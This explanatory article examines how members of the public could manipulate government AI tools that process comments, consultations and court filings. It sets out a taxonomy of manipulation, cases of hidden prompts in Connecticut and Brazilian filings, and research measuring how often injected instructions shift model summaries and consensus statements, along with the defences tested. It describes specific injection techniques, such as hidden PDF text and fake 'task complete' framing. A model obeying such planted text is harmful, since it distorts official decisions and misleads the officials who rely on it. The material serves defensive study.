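# Adversarial public submissions to government AI systems

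## How government AI tools read what the public submits

Government bodies receive a great many submissions from the public. A submission is any text or file that a member of the public sends through an official channel, such as a comment on a proposed rule, a court filing, a records request, a permit application or a complaint. Officials used to read and sort all of these by hand. Many now leave part of the reading to artificial intelligence, which groups submissions by subject, summarises them and in some offices drafts a reply. Because the channels are open to everyone, anyone can try to steer the AI by planting instructions for it, feeding it false material or writing under other people's names. How much this could achieve depends on what the software does with a submission at each step and how much of the original an official still reads.

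### Comments are not votes

Much of the public record on these tools concerns notice and comment, the US procedure in which a federal agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone, and must consider them before finishing the rule. The comments go into the docket, the public file of the rulemaking, usually through Regulations.gov. US law requires the agency to respond to every significant comment, meaning one that raises a sufficiently important point. Agencies have broad but not unlimited discretion in how they do this, according to an essay on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

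An agency must consider the content of the comments it receives. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells commenters that the process "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment often informs it better than a thousand form letters. Participants at a November 2023 meeting on AI and rulemaking said that an agency can weigh the critical comments and still decide that its rule is worth pursuing (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Summary*, 2024). A thousand copies of one letter therefore carry, in principle, one argument, and miscounting them does little harm. Overlooking the one letter with new data is more serious, because a court may then strike down the rule.

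The number of people who make a point seems to matter more in British consultations. In *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) calls the ranking of themes, which is a kind of count, "the key driver of policy recommendations". DSIT's Incubator for AI builds a consultation tool for use across government.

A single court filing, records request or permit application can decide a single outcome, whereas a comment is often one among thousands. A party to a dispute submits a court filing, the other side can usually answer it, and a judge must rule on it. In a records request, someone asks an office to find and release documents. A permit applicant makes factual claims about one project, which staff check against set standards. The use of AI on permits is still partly under study. Bloomberg Government's *EPA's Evidence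 Plan Seeks to Review Use of AI in Permitting* (2026) reported that EPA planned in April 2026 to examine how AI could help with permitting decisions.

### Large language models and prompts

Agencies wanted help with comments long before the current tools. Contractors once photocopied comments, cut them up and sorted the clippings into categories, as the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. The federal CDO Council (2021), a body of agencies' chief data officers, piloted language-processing software to speed up the analysis.

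The newer tools mostly rely on a large language model ("the model" for short), an AI system that produces text by continuing the text it receives. It has learned which continuations are likely by training on an enormous body of human writing. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, describes two consequences for agencies. The output is fluent whether or not it is accurate, and the same model can answer the same question differently each time because chance plays a part.

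A prompt is the text a model receives. In comment analysis, it usually contains the agency's instructions and the comment itself. Parker, Miracle and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, published examples in *Testing Artificial Intelligence Tools to Streamline the Public Comment-Review Process* (2024). They gave the model letters to work on and told it to break them into separate quotations, file each under a heading such as air quality, and return the result as a table. But models do not keep instructions apart from other data, as Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* explains, so text inside a submission can act as an instruction. This is called prompt injection.

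### One comment's path

Suppose a resident writes a two-page letter about a proposed drinking-water rule, prints, signs and scans it, and attaches it to a comment as a PDF. The letter enters an AI pipeline, the chain of steps from receiving a submission to an official's use of AI output about it. The steps below combine descriptions from several bodies, and a given agency may use only some of them.

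The first step, uploading a comment, involves little or no AI. The form on Regulations.gov requires comment text and a test meant to stop automated senders. People who submit as individuals must give a name, but they can choose to submit anonymously instead, and an email address is always optional. EPA generally ignores material that a commenter only links to, so a letter has to be included in the submission itself.

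Next, software extracts the text. A scan holds only a picture of a page, so optical character recognition has to work out the letters from their shapes. If a model works from the extracted text, its input is not quite what an official sees in the PDF. Parker and colleagues warn that a file type or encoding can make a system miss part of a letter, so a relevant comment may go undiscovered. In one of their tests, every available model failed on one document and returned contact details, a digital signature and email headers as if these were the comment. Those models date from early 2024, and later ones are far better at reading documents, but they still cannot recover words that were lost during extraction.

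The next step is to remove duplicates. A mass comment campaign, in which an organisation gets many people to send identical or similar comments, can fill a docket with near-copies, most of which can be found by comparing their wording. EPA posts one representative sample from such a campaign, along with the total count. Software or a clerk decides which letters are similar enough to count as copies, and people who rely on the posted docket don't see the rest. If the resident borrowed three paragraphs from a campaign and added one about the readings from her own well, her letter could be counted as a copy and her paragraph never posted.

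The model's main task is sorting responses. In May 2025, when its tool Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o, DSIT published an unusually detailed account of how the tool does this. Consult first adds background to the consultation question, then labels each free-text response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It batches the responses by label and has the model list the topics in each batch. It then merges the lists and removes wording that takes a side. Finally, it goes back through the responses one at a time and marks which of the remaining topics each one mentions, with a reason. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the topics might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".

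The model groups responses by their agree-or-disagree label before it looks for topics, so a mistake in that label can affect later steps. No response can be assigned to a topic that the merging step has removed. A point that only one person makes seems most likely to be lost at that step, yet under the American procedure it may be the point the agency has to answer. The official sees charts and a list of themes, can explore the responses behind them, and can change any label.

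The US Department of Transportation's *CAFE-public-comments*, which sorted comments on fuel-economy rules, used a simpler design. One model first checked whether a comment belonged in the "legal" category. If it did, the program gave it that label and did not check the other categories. If not, a second model tried the remaining categories in turn. A passage that argued both law and cost would therefore be labelled only as legal, and an economist who read only the economics comments would not see it. The department describes the code as an exploratory prototype and not its current method.

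Some tools also summarise comments after sorting them. EPA may use AI to summarise an individual comment, though it says its response is still based on the comment itself. The model's summary leaves material out, and an official who reads only the summary cannot see what is missing. Ascher doubts that agencies can easily check such work, since the obvious check is to reread the whole record by hand. He suggests two checks that take less work: running the model on past rulemakings and comparing its summaries with the agency's own analysis, or testing it on a sample of comments that staff independently judge significant.

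Some government AI tools may also draft the agency's responses to comments. EPA tells the public that humans draft its responses. However, *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the agency's inventory of AI uses includes a pilot in Region 8, one of its regional offices, that summarises comments and prepares draft responses. The two are hard to reconcile, though the public statement, last updated in October 2025, may describe the general practice and the pilot may be an exception. When a tool writes the first draft, the official editing it starts from the tool's selection of which points to answer.

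An official reviews the results last, and the amount of reading varies widely. DSIT reports that on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew about 2,000 responses, reviewers spent a median of 23 seconds per response checking Consult's themes and left 60% of responses unchanged. The Independent Water Commission, a review of the water sector in England and Wales, received more than 50,000 responses. Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts took 22 hours to check the results, according to the UK government's announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. That is about a second and a half per response, so unless the 22 hours leaves out some of the people involved, the experts must have checked a sample, or the results in bulk. The commission's team also read stakeholders' responses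 by hand, so a company or campaign group probably had a human reader, but an ordinary resident may not have.

### How accurate the sorting is

Consult has the fullest published test results. In an early comparison, DSIT had two policy advisers each label 200 responses to each of three questions and took a senior adviser's answers as correct. In labelling agreement, Consult matched the senior adviser about 85% of the time, roughly as often as the two policy advisers did. On themes it matched 62% of the time, compared with 70–73% for the policy advisers. The two policy advisers agreed with each other on only 62% of themes, so the correct answers were somewhat uncertain. They also skipped responses or put labels in the wrong place in 29 of 1,200 cases, while Consult made no errors of this kind.

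On the water review, the government announced that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favors Consult, because it had two chances to match and each group had only one. A fairer comparison uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a reader misses a theme or adds a wrong one. Consult also did at least as well as people on this measure, scoring 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other.

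All of this measures how well the tool reads responses in general. In 2025, DSIT listed four risks: biased models, opaque reasoning, specialist vocabulary, and legal doubts about whether officials still read every response properly. It did not list responses written to fool the tool.

### Which bodies use such tools

US agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. The 2025 edition covers 3,611 uses, 1,818 of which agencies had deployed or piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The inventories are a rough guide because agencies fill them in themselves, not always consistently. The inventories also leave out AI that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, deployed, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* points out. They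 list tools rather than rulemakings, so Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, urges people who comment on a rule to ask the agency whether it used AI, which prompts it used, and how staff checked the output.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has a tool that judges whether a commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral, although the comment process is not a vote. CDC staff began building it in July 2023, starting with comments on a change to the quarantine rules for foreign arrivals. *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, from the CDC's parent department, HHS, explains that they chose a generative model because a classifier trained on one rule's arguments might not work on the next. The department's 2024 inventory, HHS (2024), listed the project as in "implementation and assessment". By August 2026 the CDC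 was using the tool, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

According to the same report, the Department of Transportation uses "agentic" AI, software that carries out a series of steps by itself, to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. The report bases this on the department's AI use plans. The department's strategy for 2026–27, *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, lists an "Enterprise AI Public Comment Processing Analyzer" but describes only what AI "can" do with comments, so it is unclear how far along the tool is.

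EPA announced in October 2025 that it may use AI to sort and summarise comments, while it was rushing to finish deregulatory actions that included repealing its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public (Chemnick, 2025, *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*). In EPA's February 2026 *AI Use Case Inventory*, the National Law Review found one tool for comments besides the Region 8 pilot. It is meant to pick out "substantive material", and EPA had not yet deployed it. A more ambitious tool, SweetREX, is reportedly planned. It would analyse hundreds of thousands of comments and also draft the final rule. Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes the idea, says agencies could choose how much human oversight to apply.

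Britain has gone further with live consultations. Besides the Scottish and water exercises, officials used Consult on about 800 responses to a digital inclusion plan. The tool is still being tested on a small number of live consultations. Other teams can join a waiting list until a full rollout planned for 2027, according to the government's sign-up page, *Consult* (2026). The Department for Transport already uses its own Consultation Analysis Tool, built on Google's Gemini models. Officials applied it to a national transport strategy and to rules on booking driving tests, and the department puts its accuracy at up to 90%, according to Horton (2026) in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*. A second system at the department drafts replies to public enquiries for officials to review. Local government has only a pilot so far, on responses to local development plans, which MHCLG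 describes in *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026).

Brazil's labour courts apply AI to case files. A 2025 survey in the records of TRT-14, a regional labour court, counted 26 AI projects across the labour courts, 14 of them generative. Their main purposes included handling appeals, helping parties settle and drafting rulings, and most were still in development. Another regional court, TRT-4 in Rio Grande do Sul, produced a project called Galileu under the judge Rodrigo Trindade. By May 2025, Anamatra, the national association of labour judges, was devoting a class to Galileu in a course on the future of the courts.

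## What makes a submission adversarial

A submission is adversarial when it works by corrupting something the official relies on. Trying to influence the agency is not enough, since everyone who writes to an agency hopes to influence it.

Prompt injection alters the instructions of the model reading the submission, so the model does something the agency never asked for. Content poisoning leaves the instructions intact but gives the model false or slanted material, which it then processes as instructed. False attribution puts a comment under the name of an invented person or a real person who did not agree to it. Inflated volume makes the number of commenters look larger than it is, as when one office sends what look like thousands of independent letters.

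Prompt injection is the only kind of adversarial submission that needs a machine reader; the other kinds worked on people long before agencies used AI models. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) cites an example from Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, in which Cassius forges letters in different handwriting to convince Brutus that the public supports him.

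### An invented docket

Suppose an agency proposes to ban a solvent that garages use to clean engine parts, and the solvent's maker wants the ban dropped. The company attaches to its comment made-up test results in which the main substitute catches fire easily (content poisoning). It sends 300 letters in the names of real garage owners who know nothing about them (false attribution). It has software reword one letter 20,000 times and submits all the versions anonymously (inflated volume). It also hides a line in its own comment telling any AI reader to leave out the evidence on cancer (prompt injection).

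Each part makes the others more convincing. The garage owners' letters cite the fire tests, and the anonymous letters make fire the largest theme in the docket. If the hidden line works, the summary omits the cancer evidence. The official then sees a chart showing that small businesses worry about fire and hardly anyone mentions health. If staff find and delete the hidden line, the model will include the cancer evidence again, but it will still report a fire hazard that doesn't exist.

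*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) draws the line between instructing and informing differently. It tests models that draft a consensus statement from several citizens' opinions, and it counts invented statistics and false expert endorsements as styles of prompt injection. One of its examples is a fabricated opinion poll that contains no command. Under the definitions used here, that is content poisoning, because a model that relies on the poll is still following its instructions, and the same poll could mislead a human reader. The paper's results suggest that the difference matters, because direct orders and insistence that no agreement is possible changed the consensus most often, while fake statistics and false authority did so less often.

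Gudiño-Rosero uses "data poisoning" only for attacks that need more access to a system than an ordinary user has. Content poisoning needs no special access, since anyone can put a false study in a docket. Brazil's National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça), which oversees the country's courts, also treats the two problems separately. In *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026), the Council deals mainly with hidden commands in case files and asks for separate controls on the reference collections that court AI searches for background.

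### Lawful conduct that looks similar

One way to tell manipulation from ordinary advocacy is to ask whether an official would treat the submission differently if she knew how it came about. With a form letter she usually wouldn't, because the signers are real people and the letters are openly copies. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, sees such waves of comments as evidence that the public is eager to take part in government. Campaigners quoted in Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* objected to any policy that would treat comments from the public at large like fraudulent ones.

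Disguised copies are harder to classify. Form letters made up 76% of the comments in a 2014 docket of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and 90% in a 2017 one, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Critiques of 2017 FCC Comment Process Also Apply to 2014*. The 2014 form letters repeated the same text under many names, but by 2017 some groups were rotating keywords so that each letter looked unique. If every signer is real and agreed to sign, the number of speakers is accurate, so the campaign doesn't count as inflated volume. But the disguise makes one person's text look like many people's independent views, and an official who knew that would probably give the letters less weight.

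Companies often pay lawyers and trade associations to write comments, which is unobjectionable as long as the comment shows whose view it is. Payment becomes a problem when it is used to hide whose view it is, as in astroturfing, which creates an illusion of grassroots support. The Regulatory Review's essay gives the example of a business whose opposition appears to come from individual members of the community.

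The definition of content poisoning covers slanted material as well as false material, so one-sided argument comes close to it. A trade group that cites only the studies in its favour has slanted its comment, but the official knows who wrote it, and opponents can file the missing studies. Slant becomes poisoning when the submitter disguises what the material is, for example by presenting a lobbying paper as an independent laboratory's report. The agency also bears some responsibility, because if its software removes the author's name before the model processes the text, the model cannot allow for the author's interests as an official would.

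A comment that a real person wrote with AI is an ordinary comment, because the person exists and holds the view even if the AI chose the words. In August 2026, a Connecticut judge sanctioned a litigant for hidden text but welcomed honest use of AI, which lets someone who cannot afford a lawyer "put a readable document before the court" (Berman 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*). The danger is that the AI invents a source and the writer doesn't check it. The false source then misleads the agency just as a planted one would, but the writer has been careless rather than deceitful.

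### The Administrative Conference's three categories

An earlier American classification sorts comments by how they reach the agency. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a report by consultants to the Administrative Conference of the United States, describes three kinds. Mass comments arrive in far greater numbers than an agency normally receives, typically through a mass comment campaign. Computer-generated comments are written by software rather than a person. Fraudulent comments, which the consultants preferred to call "malattributed", carry the names of people who did not submit them. The Conference, which advises federal agencies on procedure, used the same categories in its recommendation later that year but called the last kind "falsely attributed".

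That last category matches false attribution almost exactly. Mass comments overlap with inflated volume only when the commenters are fake, and much of the category is lawful campaigning. Participants in the Conference's work disagreed about the value of such campaigns, and the recommendation did not settle the question. Some wanted to discourage them because rulemaking is not a popular vote, while others thought agencies could learn from them about public values or how well people would comply with a rule.

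"Computer-generated" matches none of the four kinds of manipulation, because it describes how a comment was made, not whether it misleads anyone. Some participants pointed out that a bot could usefully find broken links and wrong legal citations in a proposed rule. But the consultants noted that the statute gives the right to comment to "interested persons", and a program may not be one. The category is also outdated because it assumes that either a person or a program writes a comment, while many people now dictate a few points to a chatbot and edit the result.

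The larger gap is that the three categories don't cover prompt injection or content poisoning. A single comment typed by hand and signed with the writer's real name would fall outside all three, even if it contained a hidden command or a made-up study. In 2021 the main concerns were whether staff could handle the volume of comments and who had really written them. The standard example was the FCC's 2017 net neutrality docket, which had all three kinds of comment. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) concluded that such comments were not a crisis and reported no known evidence of widespread harm to actual rules. That was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but it offers little reassurance about text that targets a model.

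### Intent, concealment and effect

Definitions are enough to classify the clear cases. In harder cases, a court or agency could ask what the sender was trying to do (intent), whether a person reading the page could see the suspect content (concealment), or whether that content changed anything (effect). The answers often conflict, as in these five cases.

| Case | Intent to steer an AI | Concealment | Effect on the state's decision |
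|---|---|---|---|
| A visible sentence asks any AI reader not to omit the comment's main point | Yes | No | Possible |
| Hidden text targets an opponent's AI | Yes | Yes | Indirect at most |
| Someone hides text as a joke or protest | Disputed | Yes | Usually none |
| Scanning or accessibility software adds invisible text | No | Only in a technical sense | Normally harmless |
| Someone sends an instruction to a body that uses no AI | Yes | If hidden | None directly |

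No single test handles all five well, mainly because the tests suit different decisions. Concealment is a good reason to set text aside and investigate it. Blame should depend on intent. Effect matters most when an agency is deciding whether to redo its work.

The visible sentence meets the definition of prompt injection because its writer wants a model to act on it. But she asks only for what the agency should do anyway, and an official can read the request and ignore it. The Connecticut judge would allow this, since he held that the litigant was free to address the court's or an opponent's use of AI in "plain, visible words" that everyone could answer.

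The best objection to using concealment as the test for an adversarial submission is that it assumes somebody looks at the page. The experts who checked Consult's work on the British water review had so little time per response that they might well have missed a visible sentence. The injections in Gudiño-Rosero's experiment were written in ordinary prose and replaced a participant's opinion, and they still changed many of the consensus statements. A visible request can therefore be innocent and still give its writer an advantage over people who didn't think to make one. The model should ignore the request, but nobody should punish the writer for it.

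A Brazilian proposal shows how easily those two responses can be conflated. *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), from the intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais courts (CIJMG), offers judges a protective instruction for their AI tools. Under this instruction, the model must disobey any command from a party, hidden or open, about how to draft the decision, which is sound. But the model must also draft a section fining the party the maximum. A litigant who made an open request could therefore have a penalty drafted against him before any person had considered what he meant.

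In the second case, hidden text targets an opponent's AI. A labour claim in Parauapebas, Brazil, contained a hidden instruction for AI to contest the claim superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. Contesting a claim is the defendant's job, so the most likely target was the defence lawyer's software. Sagin, who heads the AI commission of the Mato Grosso bar, writes in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that the instruction could also have distorted a judge's draft.

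A court relies on each side to test the other's claims. If someone sabotages the defence with a hidden line, the judge decides on a thinner record, even though no government software read that line. The harm is therefore not just a private matter, even if the lawyer is arguably to blame for filing an AI's draft unread. Schlegel, writing as a judge in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, makes the related point that the adversarial system is in trouble if one party can guide the court's tool without the judge seeing it. In rulemaking the harm is probably smaller, because the agency reads each comment itself and does not depend on a rival trade group to rebut it.

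The Connecticut litigant also hid a greeting and a link to a SpongeBob clip, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. The greeting contained no command, so it was hidden text but not prompt injection. The law firm Alston & Bird reads the ruling as treating any hidden communication with the court as improper. That standard is strict, but a clerk who finds hidden text cannot easily tell a joke from a failed prompt injection, and the sender has an incentive to call it a joke.

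The main weakness of an intent test is that the best evidence of what someone meant often comes from the person with the most to lose. CIJMG avoids this problem by calling prompt injection inherently deliberate, but that assumes the intent the test is supposed to establish. It also advises judges to first ask the party whether the filing contains a hidden prompt, which is better because it gives someone with an innocent explanation a chance to offer it.

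Protest deserves more sympathy. The litigant said he was auditing whether the court really reviewed his filings, after it had answered some with only the word "DENIED". An open question cannot reveal whether a machine is reading, so such a test arguably has to be hidden. But he instructed the AI to agree with him, which a neutral test would not need to do, and the judge did not believe him. Anyone who wants to know whether an agency uses AI can also ask openly, though the agency may not answer.

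Invisible text can be innocent. Scanning software commonly stores the words it recognises in an invisible layer over the page image so that people can search the document. Accessible documents include image descriptions for screen readers to speak aloud to blind readers. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, by the law firm Holland & Hart, advises lawyers to check their own filings for concealed or anomalous content, which suggests that lawyers may not always know what their files contain.

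The Conselho Nacional de Justiça handles this uncertainty well by recommending that court systems separate normally visible text from anything suspicious, such as tiny type or hidden layers. The systems should keep the suspicious part and record why they set it aside, and the judge decides on any sanction. A rule that set aside all hidden text would still fail on a scanned letter, where the invisible layer may be the only text in the file. It makes more sense to check whether the invisible words match what the page shows. But an image description also adds words that a sighted reader doesn't see, so an official applying a concealment test still has to consider what the hidden words are intended to do.

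The Connecticut court did not use AI to review filings, so the litigant's instruction to an AI had no direct effect, but the judge sanctioned the litigant anyway because "the wrong lies in the attempt". The Parauapebas ruling likewise treated the offence as complete once the document was filed. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026), records the Connecticut case as a sign of risk although the court did not use AI.

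If a submission counted as adversarial only when it affected an AI system, the same filing would be an offence in one court and harmless in another, depending on software the sender may know nothing about. Holland & Hart notes that courts' approaches to AI vary and are not always public. Effects are also hard to prove, since a model's answers vary by chance. Even when the receiving body uses no AI, it is rarely the only reader. Opposing lawyers read court filings, and anyone can run a public docket through a chatbot.

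There is still a case for defining adversarial submissions by their effect. An agency with two million comments and a deadline has little reason to investigate every stray command that didn't change a model's output. It needs to know whether its summary left out something important, even if every sender was honest.

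## How a submission can act as an instruction to the model

Prompt injection is possible because a model receives the agency's instructions and the citizen's words as one stretch of text. A clerk who opens a letter knows it isn't from her manager, whatever it says, because she can see the envelope and knows how her office works. A model has only the words and any labels the agency's software puts around them.

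### One stretch of text

Suppose the agency wants a summary of the resident's letter about the drinking-water rule. Its software puts a short instruction before the letter, asking for a hundred-word summary of the comment that follows. The software then splits the combined text into tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word) and gives each token a number. The model uses the whole sequence of numbers to calculate which token is likely to come next, adds one to the end, and repeats this until the summary is finished.

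Every token in the letter affects the model's output, as it must for the model to summarise the letter. The agency's instruction affects the output in the same way, and only other tokens mark where that instruction ends. The agency wants the model to treat the letter as untrusted data, meaning outside material to analyse but never obey. Suppose the letter contains a sentence telling the reader to call the rule a success. The model could mention this odd request in its summary, or it could follow the request and call the rule a success. Developers train models on many examples in which compliance follows a request, so the model may be more likely to comply.

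Conventional software can prevent submitted text from acting as an instruction. A program that searches a database can send its command separately from the user's text, so the database never runs that text as a command. Model developers have tried to approximate this separation by marking which parts of a prompt come from the software's operator, its user or an outside source, and by training the model to give the operator's words priority. The training makes the model much less likely to obey text from the wrong source, but wording unlike anything in the training may still make it do so.

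Indirect prompt injection is the use of instructions placed in outside material rather than in the user's own message. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, studied it through a large public competition. Their study concerns AI agents that process outside emails, documents and code. A comment on a proposed rule is also outside material, but an agency's program may paste it into the same message as the agency's own request. The markers then present both as one message from one user, so even a model trained to distrust outside sources has little to identify the comment as outside material.

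### The page and the extracted text

The text that software extracts from a file can differ from the page an official sees. A PDF stores characters along with directions for drawing them, such as their size, colour and position. Extraction software typically keeps the characters and drops most of the directions, so a sentence that was invisible on the page looks like any other in the extracted text. Web pages can also contain hidden text, since their source code includes descriptions and notes that a browser doesn't display.

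Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, measured how often such text changes a summary. They made 282 web pages, half clean and half containing an instruction hidden from ordinary visitors. They gave two models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 9B, each page's full source code and visible text and asked for a one-paragraph summary. Then they checked by hand whether the summary followed the hidden instruction. In one case, the instruction asked for the style of a pirate, and the summary of some customer reviews opened with "Avast ye, matey!" Llama followed the hidden instruction on 41 of 140 pages (29%) and Gemma on 22 of 140 (16%).

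The hidden line worked in only four of the eight places the researchers tried, so its effect depended partly on where it sat. The pages also had little content to summarise. One model accurately described the customer reviews as nonsensical business jargon, and a stray instruction may have more effect when the surrounding text has so little content. On the other hand, anyone would notice a summary written in pirate speech. If the hidden line had asked the model to leave out one of the complaints, the summary would have read normally.

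The hidden lines reached the models in this test only because the researchers supplied the source code instead of just the visible text. An agency's exposure therefore depends partly on what it extracts from a submission, before the model's own resistance matters. Extracting only the visible text does not remove visible instructions, and the best measurements for a civic task come from an experiment in which every instruction was visible.

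### Summaries and labels

A tool like the CDC's only has to label a comment as supporting a rule, opposing it or neutral, so an injection can at most change one label to another. That still does damage, and a wrong label looks no different from a right one. But staff can relabel a sample by hand and count the disagreements, as DSIT did with Consult, and a program can reject any output that isn't on the list of labels.

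A free-form summary isn't limited to a fixed list of answers, so an injection can make it drop a study, turn "this would close my shop" into "some concern about costs", or open with the weakest argument. Summaries sometimes do these things without an injection too. Two careful officials would summarise the same letter differently, so a checker has no correct answer to compare with. If a sentence from the letter is missing, she can't easily tell whether an injection removed it, the model missed it, or it didn't fit into a hundred words.

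The number of submissions in a prompt probably matters as much as the form of the output. When the model labels each comment in a separate prompt, an injection can only make it misread the comment that contains the injection, which most senders would have little reason to want. When several comments share a prompt, a line in one can change what the model reports about the others. Consult is therefore more exposed at the step where the model lists the topics in a whole batch, because an injection could in principle keep someone else's point off the list.

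### An experiment with consensus statements

Chapter 3 of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, based on joint work with Zambrano, Grandi and Hidalgo, tests what happens when several people's words share one prompt. It reuses opinions from a 2023 UK experiment in which people in groups of about five each wrote their views on a public question, such as the minimum wage or climate change, and a model drafted a statement of the group's common ground. The original data cover 1,034 participants. The team kept only questions that begin with "Should", because people can answer those with yes, no or not sure, and drew a test sample covering 62 of them.

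For each group, the team had a model write a consensus statement from the real opinions, then replaced one participant's opinion with an injection and had the same model write the statement again. The team wrote the injections in readable English, using five rhetorical styles. Some injections favoured the policy and others opposed it. Some contained an instruction to drop the task, while others contained a false claim that the task was already complete, followed by a new task. The team tested seven models from Meta, Alibaba, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and two Swiss universities. Each was either small enough to run on a single specialised chip or cheap to use over the internet.

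A separate classifier then labelled every statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing with it or ambiguous, the only three labels it can give. It was about 98% accurate on opinions outside its training data, but the thesis does not report its accuracy on the consensus statements.

The team also threw out every pair in which the first statement, written without any attack, failed to match the majority of its group. The thesis reports failure rates of 56% to 63% across four systems, including the one from the original UK experiment. These rates may be high partly because the standard was strict. If three people favoured a policy and two opposed it, the statement had to favour the policy, but a statement meant to express common ground might reasonably stay in the middle. After this filter, 35,521 pairs remained.

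The main result is the misalignment rate, the share of pairs in which the label changed after the injection. The following table illustrates this with invented data for 100 pairs, all with an injection in favour of the policy.

| Before the injection | After: agrees | After: ambiguous | After: disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 34 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| Ambiguous | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Disagrees | 14 | 6 | 20 | 40 |

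The 34 + 6 + 20 = 60 statements on the diagonal kept their label. The other 40 changed, so the misalignment rate is 40/100, or 40%. This rate includes eight statements that moved away from what the attacker wanted: four from agreement to ambiguity, two from agreement to disagreement and two from ambiguity to disagreement. Within individual rows, the injection moved 12 of the 20 ambiguous statements (60%) and 14 of the 40 disagreeing ones (35%) to agreement.

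In the real data, injections in favour of a policy moved 79.2% of ambiguous statements and 58% of disagreement statements to agreement. Injections against a policy moved 49.2% of ambiguous statements and 35.3% of agreement statements to disagreement. Ambiguous statements were easier to shift in every model. Gudiño-Rosero attributes this to the lack of a clear majority in a closely divided group. If that is right, injections work best on closely divided questions, where a public body most needs a faithful account of what people think.

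The chapter doesn't explain why pushing for a policy worked so much better than pushing against it. It may be easier to get a model to write in favour of something than against it, but this is a guess.

Emotional appeals, false authority and fake statistics changed fewer statements than direct orders and claims that no agreement was possible. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that the attacks work less by persuading the models than by exploiting their failure to distinguish participants' opinions from directives, and that filtering the surface of the text is unlikely to fix this. However, most of the fake-statistics texts also included an instruction about what the consensus should be, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of false information from that of instructions. The claims that no agreement was possible presumably made clear statements ambiguous, which raises the misalignment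 rate without moving the group toward the attacker's view.

The team also examined which political parties would have gained from the shifts by matching the questions to 15 parties' 2024 manifestos. In nearly all the models, injections that aligned with right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than those that aligned with left-wing parties the team classed as pro-independence. No party was involved in the experiment. A model did the matching, and some of its classifications are odd. For example, it classed the Conservatives as supporting government-funded healthcare and education but opposing free healthcare for all citizens. The result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

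More fundamentally, the experiment changes two things at once. Each injection replaces a real opinion, so the group loses a member and gains an attacker. In a group split three to two, losing one of the three leaves a tie. The injected text also argues for a side, so even a model that treated it as an honest opinion would sometimes have changed its statement. Replacing the same opinion with an ordinary, strongly worded one would have separated these effects from the effect of the instruction. Because a model's answers vary by chance, some statements would also have changed label if the team had run the same prompt twice.

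Still, the injected text caused much of the shift. With injections against the policy, 49.2% of ambiguous statements moved to disagreement, so at most 50.8% can have moved to agreement. With injections in favour, 79.2% moved to agreement. If the two sets of ambiguous statements were alike, the direction of the injected text accounts for a difference of at least 28 percentage points, which neither chance nor the loss of a participant can explain.

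These numbers are hard to apply to a docket. One participant in five supplies a fifth of the opinions, while one commenter in a batch of 500 supplies very little. An argument would lose force at that ratio, but an instruction might not, because a single line addressed to the model can apply to the whole output. The experiment also tracked only the overall stance of a statement, so a summary that kept the right stance but left out one commenter's data on well contamination would have counted as a success.

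### The combined defence and its results

The team then built a three-layer defence and tested it on one of the seven models, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B. The first layer is a detector, a second model that checks each opinion against written rules and replaces any it flags with a note that the opinion has been deleted. The second layer, structured opinions, rewrites each remaining opinion as a label (agree, disagree or ambiguous) and a short list of reasons, so the model writing the consensus never receives the participant's own words. The third layer is extra training on 239 questions outside the test sample, which rewarded the model for writing out a count of who held which view and applying the majority rule to that count before drafting the statement.

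| Defence | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and extra training | 20.2% |

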